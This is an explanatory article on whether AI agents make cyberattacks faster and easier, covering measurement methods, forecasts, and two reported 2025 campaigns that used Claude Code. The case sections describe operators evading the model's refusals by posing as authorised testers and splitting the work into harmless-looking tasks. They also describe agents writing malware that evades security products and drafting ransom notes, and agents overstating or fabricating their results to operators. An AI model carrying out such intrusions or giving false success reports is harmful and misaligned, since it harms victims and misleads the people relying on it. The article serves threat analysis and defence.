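# Do AI agents make cyberattacks faster and easier? The evidence on speed, skill and success rates

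## What an intrusion involves and how speed, skill and success are measured

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with whatever the intruder does inside. Criminals mostly break in to steal data or to lock it and demand a ransom, while states mostly break in to spy. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, with software to help at particular steps. Some intruders now hand part of it to AI agents, which are language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) that run tools, read the results and choose their next step towards a goal. Many researchers and security companies argue that agents shorten attacks and let people carry out attacks they previously lacked the skill for. Judging that argument requires knowing what work an intrusion involves, how much of it an agent takes over, and what the published figures measure.

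### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder starts by choosing a target and learning which of its computers face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder then looks for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program, a stolen password or an employee whom a caller can talk into helping. Using the weakness gives the intruder a foothold, which is the first machine or account they control in the network. The foothold is seldom what they came for, so they look around, collect more passwords and move to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Once they reach something valuable, they copy, encrypt or destroy it.

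Analysts have two standard ways of dividing up an intrusion. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's "cyberattack chain" has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (keeping a channel open to the captured machine), and actions on objectives. The non-profit MITRE maintains a finer scheme, ATT&CK, a table that lists the known techniques for each of fourteen attacker goals, from reconnaissance to impact. ATT&CK has a separate column for lateral movement, which is not a separate stage in Lockheed Martin's chain.

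The stages of an intrusion take very different amounts of time. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each stage of thirteen famous attacks without AI. The attacks included the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. On average, weaponization accounted for about 36% of the estimated total time, reconnaissance for 19%, exploitation (the break-in itself) for about 10%, and installation for 3%.

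Those shares rest on one or two experts per attack, and the researchers picked the attacks for their exceptional impact. Ordinary crime probably looks different, because much of it needs no custom-built code. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) that some 82% of the malicious activity it detected in 2025 involved no malware; the intruders used valid passwords and trusted connections. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reported that intruders got in through software flaws in 32% of the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year, and through deceptive phone calls in another 11%. For an intruder who buys a password, the harder part is more likely to be finding a way through an unfamiliar network afterwards, which takes patience as much as skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body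 that tests advanced models, estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

### From advice to unattended work

A chatbot can help at each of these stages, but only by answering questions. The attacker asks how to do something, reads the answer and types the command. If it fails, they copy the error message back and ask again. They need to know enough to ask the right questions and to notice when an answer is wrong.

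With an agent, software carries out that loop. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, similarly distinguishes agents, which complete multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, from earlier systems, which only answered queries. The software around the model, called its scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, a controller program gave the model a goal and a description of the target, then executed one command at a time and returned each result until the model had solved the puzzle or used up thirty turns.

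A model's results depend partly on its scaffold. When AISI improved the scaffold around a leading model without changing the model, success on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI also found that its best scaffold needed only about 13% as much text processing as an unoptimised one to reach the same performance. A test with a crude scaffold can therefore understate what a model would do with a better one, and anyone who distributes a good scaffold also distributes some of the skill that went into building it.

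Automated attack tools existed long before language models. A vulnerability scanner, for example, runs without supervision, but it works through a fixed list of checks. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that reason about their approach and change it as they go. It proposes six levels, based on the car industry's scale for self-driving, from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (no human involvement under any conditions). According to *CAI Fluency* (2025), a Level 3 system can carry out a complete attack sequence in a specific, well-defined scenario. A Level 4 system aims to handle a whole security assessment while a person oversees it. Level 5 was still an aspiration when both papers appeared.

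For following the evidence, a coarser division is enough:

- Advice: the model explains or writes code, and a person does everything else.
- Supervised execution: the agent runs the commands, while a person sets the tasks, approves the important steps and steps in when it gets stuck.
- Unattended running: a person supplies a goal and comes back for the result.

One campaign can mix these. In a September 2025 espionage operation catalogued by MITRE, an agent did work at almost every stage, but human operators reviewed its summary of the stolen data before any of the data left the network. Humans can also take the supporting role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a general scale of autonomy on which the AI is first a tool, then a consultant, then a collaborator. At the fourth level, "expert", the AI leads the work and the human gives feedback or performs subtasks for it.

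*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) rates 39 of 47 offensive systems in published research as highly autonomous, most of them running with no human approval, and lists planning errors and lost context as their main failures. That figure does not show how criminals work, because these systems often run in sealed test environments, where mistakes have no consequences. On a live network, one clumsy command can alert the defenders and lose the foothold, so an intruder has good reason to keep supervising the system.

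### Speed

People who say that AI makes attacks "easier" may mean that attacks take less time, that less skilled people can mount them, or that more of them succeed. One of these can change without the others. An agent might let an expert finish a week's work in an hour without making the attack more likely to succeed, or let a thousand novices launch attacks that nearly all fail. Rodriguez and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating "throughput uplift" (more attacks, faster) from "capability uplift" (more people able to launch sophisticated ones).

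The simplest measure of speed is the time from the start of an attack to its end. It usually leaves out preparation, because only the attackers know when that began. Using it also assumes that attackers want to be fast, but spies often don't. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before anyone detected them, compared with 14 days across all cases.

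Breakout time is a narrower measure, running from first entry to the start of lateral movement. It is roughly how long defenders have to contain an intruder on one machine. CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The quickest took 27 seconds. The average includes only intrusions that spread beyond the first machine, so it would stay the same if agents caused many more attempts that stalled there.

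Time to exploit is measured for each software flaw, not each intrusion, and is the time between a flaw becoming public and its use in attacks. Some published figures use a different starting point. Mandiant counts from the release of the vendor's fix, and on that basis its average fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, according to the trade publication Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. For 2025, Kutscher gives an estimated average of minus seven days. The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them or has a fix. The measure misses any exploitation that nobody saw or disclosed, and Google Cloud noted in an older analysis that first exploitation dates often never become public.

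None of these measures shows why the times changed. The steep fall to five days came in 2023, when the best models still failed more than nine in ten apprentice-level cyber tasks in AISI's tests. An even steeper drop has an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Many criminal groups specialise in gaining footholds, which they pass to other groups that do the damage. The median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to the first group increasingly installing the second group's software during the initial break-in.

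### Skill

The measure for skill is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that measure the effect of AI access on human performance, through randomised trials or similar methods. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the AI and the other only what it would have had anyway, such as a search engine, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the AI is the only plausible cause of a large enough difference between the groups.

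How much AI appears to help attackers depends on whom a study recruits. AISI grades its test tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, from technical non-expert through apprentice (under a year) and practitioner to expert (typically ten years or more). Those grades measure what a model can do by itself, and a model that solves expert tasks may still be of little use to a beginner who cannot direct it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the gains are largest for mid-skilled groups with enough technical knowledge to check the model's output. Less skilled operators often fail to notice its mistakes. If that is right, an average over a mixed group of participants will hide most of the difference between skill levels, and a trial on novices alone will miss the people who gain most.

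Uplift studies also give participants a set task and limited hours, while a real attacker can spend months and drop any target that proves hard. Comparing people with and without AI also makes less sense as agents improve, because a person who only types in a goal contributes very little for the AI to improve. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) therefore compared agents directly with human participants in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

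### Success

In real attacks, the success rate is the number of confirmed intrusions divided by the number of targets attempted. In tests, it is the number of completed runs divided by the total number of runs. Both numbers are hard to measure in real attacks.

The number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate, is usually unknown. Failed attempts mostly leave a few lines in a log that nobody reads, and attackers do not publish their totals. A count of attacks cannot replace a success rate. CrowdStrike observed 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but the increase could reflect more effective attackers, busier ones, or more attackers who had taken up AI.

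The numerator of a success rate should include only confirmed successes, because an agent can report that a task succeeded when it did not. An operator's own tally, or a log of the agent's statements, will count these false completions as successes. Testers can avoid the problem by checking independent evidence, as the consultancy Booz Allen did in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which scored agents by what the target network's logs proved they had done. Even a well-confirmed rate doesn't measure how important the targets were, since it counts a hospital the same as an abandoned test server. A low rate can also still mean many victims when attackers can easily make many attempts.

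### Where the evidence comes from

AI companies have the closest view of how attackers use their models, because the requests and often the agent's commands pass through their servers. They see much less of what then happens on the victim's network, and nothing of attackers who run freely downloadable models on their own machines. Sorting the activity they do see into older categories can also miss new behaviour. When the AI developer Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity, every one matched an ATT&CK entry, but ATT&CK had no identifier for an agent directing a whole attack by itself, the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart.

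Incident responders reconstruct an intrusion from the traces on the victim's machines, so they can establish that it happened and what damage it did. It is often hard to tell from those traces whether a person or an agent issued the commands, and sometimes the traces no longer exist. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks that kept logs for 90 days. Mandiant's investigators did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. They based that judgement on over 500,000 hours of casework, which covered only victims who discovered the intrusion and whose cases reached Mandiant.

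Government warnings can draw on secret intelligence and on reports from many victims, but they tend to give conclusions without the supporting evidence.

Experiments with people can isolate what AI adds, which records of real attacks cannot. But they are slow, and newer models come out while researchers are writing up the results. The American research organisation RAND finished its 157-participant trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in January 2026. By April, colleagues of the researchers were already testing a newer generation of models.

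Tests of the models themselves are quicker to repeat. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string of text. CTFs are easy to score and show whether a model has a particular skill, such as exploiting one kind of flaw. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute wanted a harder test because CTFs are unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent has to link many steps into a whole attack. Unlike a CTF, it can show whether an agent stays on track over a long operation.

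The ranges that AISI used in April 2026 also had a large gap, because they contained no active defenders, meaning people or systems that notice an attack under way and respond. Agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI reported that by May a newer version of the model had completed both of the institute's ranges. Undefended ranges therefore can no longer show differences between the strongest agents, and testing those agents against defended networks has become more useful.

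## The argument before autumn 2025 and the first extortion case

Until August 2025, there was little public evidence of agents taking part in real intrusions, so arguments about whether they would make attacks faster and easier had to rely on how intrusions work and how models performed in tests.

### Why agents might speed up attacks and add attackers

The argument starts from a shortage of skilled labour. Most steps of an attack, from picking a target to writing a convincing message to an employee, used to need a skilled person. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that replacing those people with AI could produce far more attacks. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) pointed out that the most sophisticated operations often take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work. Withers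 thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, since attackers have to prepare their access long before anyone knows which targets will matter.

Agents could ease the shortage because they work in parallel and don't need rest. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by entering its model Claude in seven security competitions. In one, which set AI agents against human teams, the researcher in charge started the software 32 minutes late and then went back to moving house. Several copies of Claude worked on different puzzles at once, solved 19 of 20, and finished 30th out of 161 teams.

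The other contests showed that running more copies of a model helps much less with tasks the model can't do than with tasks it can. In one, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. It solved none in the two hardest contests. Claude also had trouble during long runs. In a contest about defending a network, one server displayed an animated aquarium at every login, and the text-drawn fish filled the model's working memory until it lost track of what it was doing. In another, Anthropic reported, Claude drifted into "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of working.

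The next premise is that models supply expert knowledge on demand. An intruder who encounters an unfamiliar database normally has to study it or find a colleague who knows it. A model has some knowledge of most common systems, so one person could cover several specialities, and a beginner could use skills they never learned. The weakness is that a beginner can't tell when the model is wrong. Withers argued that attackers can tolerate such errors better than defenders can, because a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a faulty defensive tool can disrupt the company it protects. That seems right for a criminal trying hundreds of targets, but it is less convincing for a spy who has spent months getting into one network and could lose access through a single mistake.

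Finally, users can state a goal in plain language instead of typing technical commands. In a competition for high-school students, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying information into a chat window and discussing the puzzles with it. It went much faster once it could run standard security tools itself, because it no longer depended on a person to relay messages.

Running agents in parallel mainly helps skilled attackers, because someone still has to choose sensible goals and check the results. Even an expert would become the bottleneck again if twenty agents all needed checking. Agents that supply expertise and accept goals in plain language could bring in new attackers, but only if they are reliable enough for people who can't supervise them.

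### Metasploit and the limits that are not technical

Sceptics replied that hacking had been automated before. Metasploit is a free framework that packages known ways of exploiting software flaws so that users don't have to write the code themselves. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an article about the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November of that year, reported that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit and similar tools. People have found these tools useful for decades, but according to the article, their arrival did not meaningfully increase what hackers could do or how severe their attacks were.

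The article also said that people who break into systems legally, to test them, kept reporting only incremental gains from AI, and that it would be odd if criminals alone were getting dramatic ones. But Withers cited an exception, XBOW, a start-up that sells automated security testing, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 brought "a significant leap" in its system's performance.

The Metasploit comparison is weaker than it looks. Ars Technica gave no figures for harm before and after the tool appeared, and nobody can observe the same decades without it. Security teams use Metasploit too, so its benefits to attackers and defenders may have partly cancelled out. It also automates a different part of the job. A Metasploit user has to know which exploit suits the target, understand the output and decide what to do next, whereas an agent does these things itself. Still, the comparison is a useful warning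 against assuming that saving attackers time must cause proportionally more damage.

A separate objection is that a lack of technical skill may not be what limits criminals. An extortionist also has to find victims who can afford to pay, persuade them to pay, launder the money and avoid arrest. If a gang can only handle a few negotiations at a time, doubling the number of networks it can enter won't double its income. The trade in access to hacked networks also supports this objection, because a criminal with money could already buy access instead of learning to get it.

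This objection applies to some attackers more than others. Spies don't need their victims to pay, and those who work for their own government from inside the country have little reason to fear arrest. Agents can also do some of the commercial work, such as sorting through possible victims or estimating what a company can afford. They are much less help with laundering money or hiding from the police, and using a commercial model adds the risk that the company running it may notice the attack.

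Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each. The study's publisher, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in its summary that there is no single answer and that AI will improve some aspects, hinder others and leave some unchanged.

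### What would decide between them

If skilled labour is the main limit, cheap agents should lead to more confirmed victims per attacker, and some of those attackers should have no history of skilled hacking. If the main limits are getting paid and avoiding arrest, attempts and footholds should multiply while the number of ransoms paid stays roughly flat. Similarly, if the Metasploit comparison holds, agents should become a normal part of the attacker's toolkit and total harm should change little.

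To tell these apart, researchers need to count attempts as well as victims. They also need to account for better defence, since flat losses could also mean that defenders had adopted AI just as quickly. The claims about speed and skill need different evidence. One well-documented case can show that an agent let somebody attack faster than a person could type, but not that beginners have become capable, because the attacker may already have been an expert. To show that, researchers need to know who the attackers were or run experiments with beginners they recruit.

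### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the most carefully worded predictions. Its assessments draw on classified intelligence and use a fixed scale of probability words, from "remote chance" through "unlikely", "realistic possibility" and "highly likely" to "almost certain".

The NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It also estimated how much AI would add to the abilities of three groups of attackers, on a scale where "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

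| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceptive messages and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
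| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

So the NCSC expected AI to help attackers get into systems and take data out, but to do almost nothing for the work in between, which it thought would still rely on human expertise. That was a reasonable view of chatbots. The forecast also assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period it covered.

In its second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the NCSC now thought it "highly likely" that AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into networks. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial security-testing tools, and to sell the result as a service to novices. AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when it is exploited, which was already down to days. But fully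 automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", and skilled people would have to stay involved.

The prediction of wider access has largely come true. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September 2026, largely because attack frameworks and cheap, capable models had become widely available. Developers had built these frameworks for authorised testing, much as the NCSC had anticipated. The agency had also expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack, and in November 2026 it found that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

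It is less clear that total harm has risen as predicted. Three weeks before that report, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, described a surge in the number of flaws software companies were finding and fixing, but said exploitation had not yet risen to match. Both observations can be true, because more attackers can start using AI before the total number of successful attacks changes much.

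According to Mandiant's figures, exploitation did get faster. But this was the NCSC's safest prediction, because the time taken to exploit vulnerabilities had been shrinking for years before agents became capable.

The forecast about full automation is the hardest to score. People still made key decisions in the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, and the AISI ranges that a model completed in 2026 were undefended, so neither disproves the NCSC's judgement. Even so, agents came closer to full automation than the word "unlikely" might have led readers to expect. The NCSC had also warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely". In December 2026 it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its newer forecasts run to 2028, and it thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology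 at scale by then, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

Withers's CNAS report, published in September 2025, was more conditional. Withers thought AI had probably helped defenders more than attackers so far, but that this could change. If the best results require running an expensive model for a long time, a defender may not be able to afford that for a whole network, while an attacker can concentrate on a small part of it. Automating every stage of an attack would also remove the months of human preparation. Withers thought an "autonomous hacker" that could do this was still "speculative", and described the practical effects of AI as "largely incremental for now".

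Parts of the report were soon out of date. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in the same month that it appeared. Withers had also cited a finding by the research organisation METR that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the doubling time for cyber tasks had been 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models substantially exceeded that trend. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who planned around the seven-month figure would probably have prepared too slowly.

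Withers had seen warning signs in the scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, where Claude models went from 20% in February 2025 to about 55% in May. But there was no evidence that such scores carried over outside tests, and Withers noted that performance in controlled evaluations was outpacing real-world usefulness.

### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Some of that evidence had been published a few weeks earlier, in August, in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The report described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the owners paid. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organisations. Anthropic said only that it had "potentially" affected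 at least 17 in the previous month, so fewer may be known to have lost data.

The operator decided on the crime and wrote a file of standing instructions for the agent. The file gave preferred attack methods and criteria for ranking targets, and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic also published a simulated summary of the operator's requests, in which the operator supplied access details for a company, told the agent to act without hesitation and wanted it to move on to the next victim afterwards.

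The agent did much of the rest:

- It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country and technology.
- Inside the networks, it found the important servers, collected passwords and helped the operator move between machines.
- It wrote malicious software and revised it when security products blocked the first attempts.
- It copied and organised the stolen records, then used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand.
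- It wrote a ransom note for each victim, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency, and a few were higher.

Withers recounted that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had all earlier reported catching state-sponsored groups using chatbots for research, translation and coding, but had found no fundamentally new abilities. Those groups used the model's answers but did the hacking themselves. The extortion case counted as a step beyond advice, even though a person was directing the agent. The agent issued commands on the victims' networks, read the output and adjusted. The operator's file only stated preferences, and according to Anthropic, the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

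Anthropic's accounts differ somewhat on how much the person did. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). Anthropic's written account of the break-ins describes "real-time assistance" and "guidance", which sounds more like collaboration. The operation as a whole is probably best described as supervised execution, with the agent working more independently on scanning and data analysis than on the break-ins.

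The case supports the argument about labour fairly well. One person seems to have run many intrusions within a month, and Klein said such work might previously have needed a team. But Anthropic did not compare this with what a skilled extortionist could do in a month without an agent, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The extortion case is poor evidence that beginners can now do the same. Klein was talking about what a single "sophisticated actor" could achieve, and someone who can write down detailed attack methods already knows a lot about hacking. Anthropic still concluded that the complexity of an attack no longer indicates the attacker's skill. Other cases in the same report fit that conclusion better, such as those of people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware. But writing malicious software is only one part of an intrusion, and people could already buy it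 from criminal suppliers.

The case also counts against the NCSC's 2024 estimate that AI would give organised criminals only minimal help with lateral movement. Claude helped with this during live intrusions, within the two years the forecast covered. The case is not evidence against the estimate of no uplift for novices, because this operator was probably not a novice.

The evidence on the non-technical limits to crime is mixed. The agent found potential victims, priced the demands and suggested other ways to profit, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it. Sceptics might have expected people to keep doing that work. But Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid. It also did not say how many organisations the operator tried to break into, although one of its simulated summaries includes a list of abandoned targets. Using a commercial model also exposed the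 operator, since Anthropic detected the activity, banned the accounts and passed technical details to other organisations.

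## The November 2025 report of an espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

Anthropic said that people were still "very much in the loop" in the extortion case. On 13 November 2025, it described an operation in which people were much less involved. Nearly everything publicly known about this operation comes from Anthropic, chiefly from its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

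Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, the coding agent that the extortionist also used, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention.

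According to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), as many as four intrusions succeeded, and some yielded sensitive information. Anthropic did not name the victims. It told the newspaper that the hackers had not breached the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Some accounts gave the number of targets as the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by stating that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations.

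Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified under oath to Congress that December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that most of the attempts had failed and that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Some intrusions may have continued, because Anthropic saw signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams.

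### Who did what

A human operator entered a target. The attack framework that the group had built to direct Claude then split the work into small jobs and gave them to many copies of the model. The copies mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, often for several targets at once. Once inside, they collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. They also kept written records so the work could resume days later or pass to another operator. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators posed as security testers, and each small job looked harmless by itself.

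People kept the riskiest decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter summary published under the same title, Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the human's part consisted of replies such as "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

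Anthropic gave times for two sequences of work:

| Sequence | What the agent did | Agent's time | What the person did | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, then used it and explored the network | 1–4 hours | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in | 2–10 minutes |
| Taking data from a database | Logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account records, created a hidden account for later access, sorted the data and summarised it | 2–6 hours | Reviewed the summary and approved what to take | 5–20 minutes |

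If the longer runs needed the longer reviews, the operator spent one minute reviewing for every 18 to 30 minutes the agent worked. At that rate, one operator could in principle oversee 18 to 30 runs at once.

That would save a lot of human time. It is harder to tell how much faster the attacks went, because Anthropic did not say how long a skilled team with ordinary tools would have needed for the same work. Both sequences also succeeded, and Anthropic published no times for the targets that the group failed to enter, which were the majority.

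### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic has worded the estimate in different ways. The full report gives it as a share of "tactical operations", while the summary gives it as a share of "the campaign", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out. In written testimony, Graham described it as the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated. In the remaining 10 to 20%, people directed Claude and reviewed its output.

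The full report's wording is the safest to rely on. Tactical work means hands-on steps such as scanning a network, trying a password or querying a database. The term excludes building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". The group also had to connect the framework to its hacking tools and keep the servers behind it running.

Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and the patterns in them, but it published no formula. If the company was mostly counting actions, the method inflates the agent's share. Trying a thousand passwords would count as a thousand actions and approving a break-in as only one, though the approval may take more knowledge than all the password attempts. The company also sees only what passes through Claude. If an operator spent an afternoon testing a stolen password by hand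 or repairing a server, Anthropic would probably not know. The AI's share of all the work in the campaign was therefore probably below 80%, although nobody outside the group can say by how much.

The two timed sequences are another reason for caution, because the person spent only about 3 to 6% as much time on them as the agent did, well below the 10 to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic attributed to people. Either the operators did a lot of work outside these sequences, or Anthropic's estimate measures something other than hours.

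The figure measures how much of the work the agent did, not how often it succeeded, so it counts scans that found nothing and exploits that failed.

The request rate was part of Anthropic's evidence that the agent worked independently. Anthropic's summary first reported a peak of "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have read each reply before sending the next request. But the group ran many accounts in parallel, so the total is a poor measure of the speed of any one attack, and ordinary scanning software also works faster than people can follow. The rate is good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence that the agent made good decisions. Anthropic also observed that Claude read far more data than it wrote, which fits an agent sorting through stolen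 files better than a chatbot explaining things to a user.

Graham gave Anthropic's "preliminary estimate" that Claude, under one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team. This rough headcount doesn't show how much time the group saved, and it depends on what tools one imagines the ten people using. CyberScoop quoted a similar objection from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency. She said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up and which standard tools could have done as well.

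As in the extortion case, people supervised the AI agent as it carried out the campaign, though for long stretches nobody was watching closely. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Anthropic to testify, similarly described it as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in the headline of its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

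### False completions and the cost of checking

Claude often told its operators that it had succeeded when it had not. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported access to an internal system that it had never entered. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", but gave no rate for either.

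An attacker can easily expose a false password by trying it, although a failed login on a live network may alert the defenders. A worthless "discovery" is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to be an expert who knows what is already public and what an intelligence service would want.

If checking one reported success takes ten minutes and only half the reports are true, the operator spends twenty minutes checking for each real result, instead of the ten it would take if every report were true. The checking time per real result equals the time for one check divided by the share of reports that are true. A faster agent doesn't reduce this time and may only produce a longer queue of reports to check. If false completions doubled the review time in Anthropic's two examples, one person could oversee 9–15 runs instead of 18–30.

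Anthropic did not say whether its timings include this kind of checking. But Graham told Congress that operators had to spend more time validating all claimed results, which limited the operation's effectiveness.

The group's framework automatically tested whether an exploit had worked, so the operators did not have to rely on Claude's report for that step. Such tests are useful when software can give a definite answer, as it can for an exploit or a password, but they help much less in judging whether a stolen document matters.

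An attack can also fail because the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished and stops while a real way in is still available. Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that this unreliability might explain why the group got into so few of its targets. Large technology companies and government agencies are also hard to break into, however, and Anthropic did not explain the individual failures.

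### Whether newer agents still overstate their results

The models available in September 2025 are now old, so later measurements are better evidence of whether this obstacle will last. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 freely available attack frameworks on capture-the-flag challenges. Eight reported a false answer on at least one challenge. Some had mistaken similar-looking text for the hidden string, and in other cases the framework itself wrongly treated the task as finished.

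Most of these runs used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. False answers still appeared when the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, both much newer than the models in the GTG-1002 campaign. Peng and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in how such systems work rather than in one particular model. But the "at least one challenge" measure shows only that false completions are widespread among frameworks, not how many of an agent's reports are false.

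Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *From Assistant to Agent*. They set up 20 targets, each with a publicly known flaw, and tested three systems, each with two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. They told the systems which flaw to exploit and what to bring back as proof, such as the contents of a particular file. They ran each combination of system and model three times on every target, for a total of 360 runs, and read the complete record of every run.

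The systems reported 132 successes, but 63 of them, almost half, were invalid by the researchers' standard.

That standard was stricter than an attacker's. Yu and colleagues rejected runs in which a system guessed the answer or reached it by a route unrelated to the assigned flaw, but a real intruder would accept any way in. The share of reports that an attacker would have found worthless may therefore have been lower. Still, the conditions were favourable, because the systems were told which flaw to target and given a clear description of success. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar network has neither advantage, so reports there could easily be less reliable.

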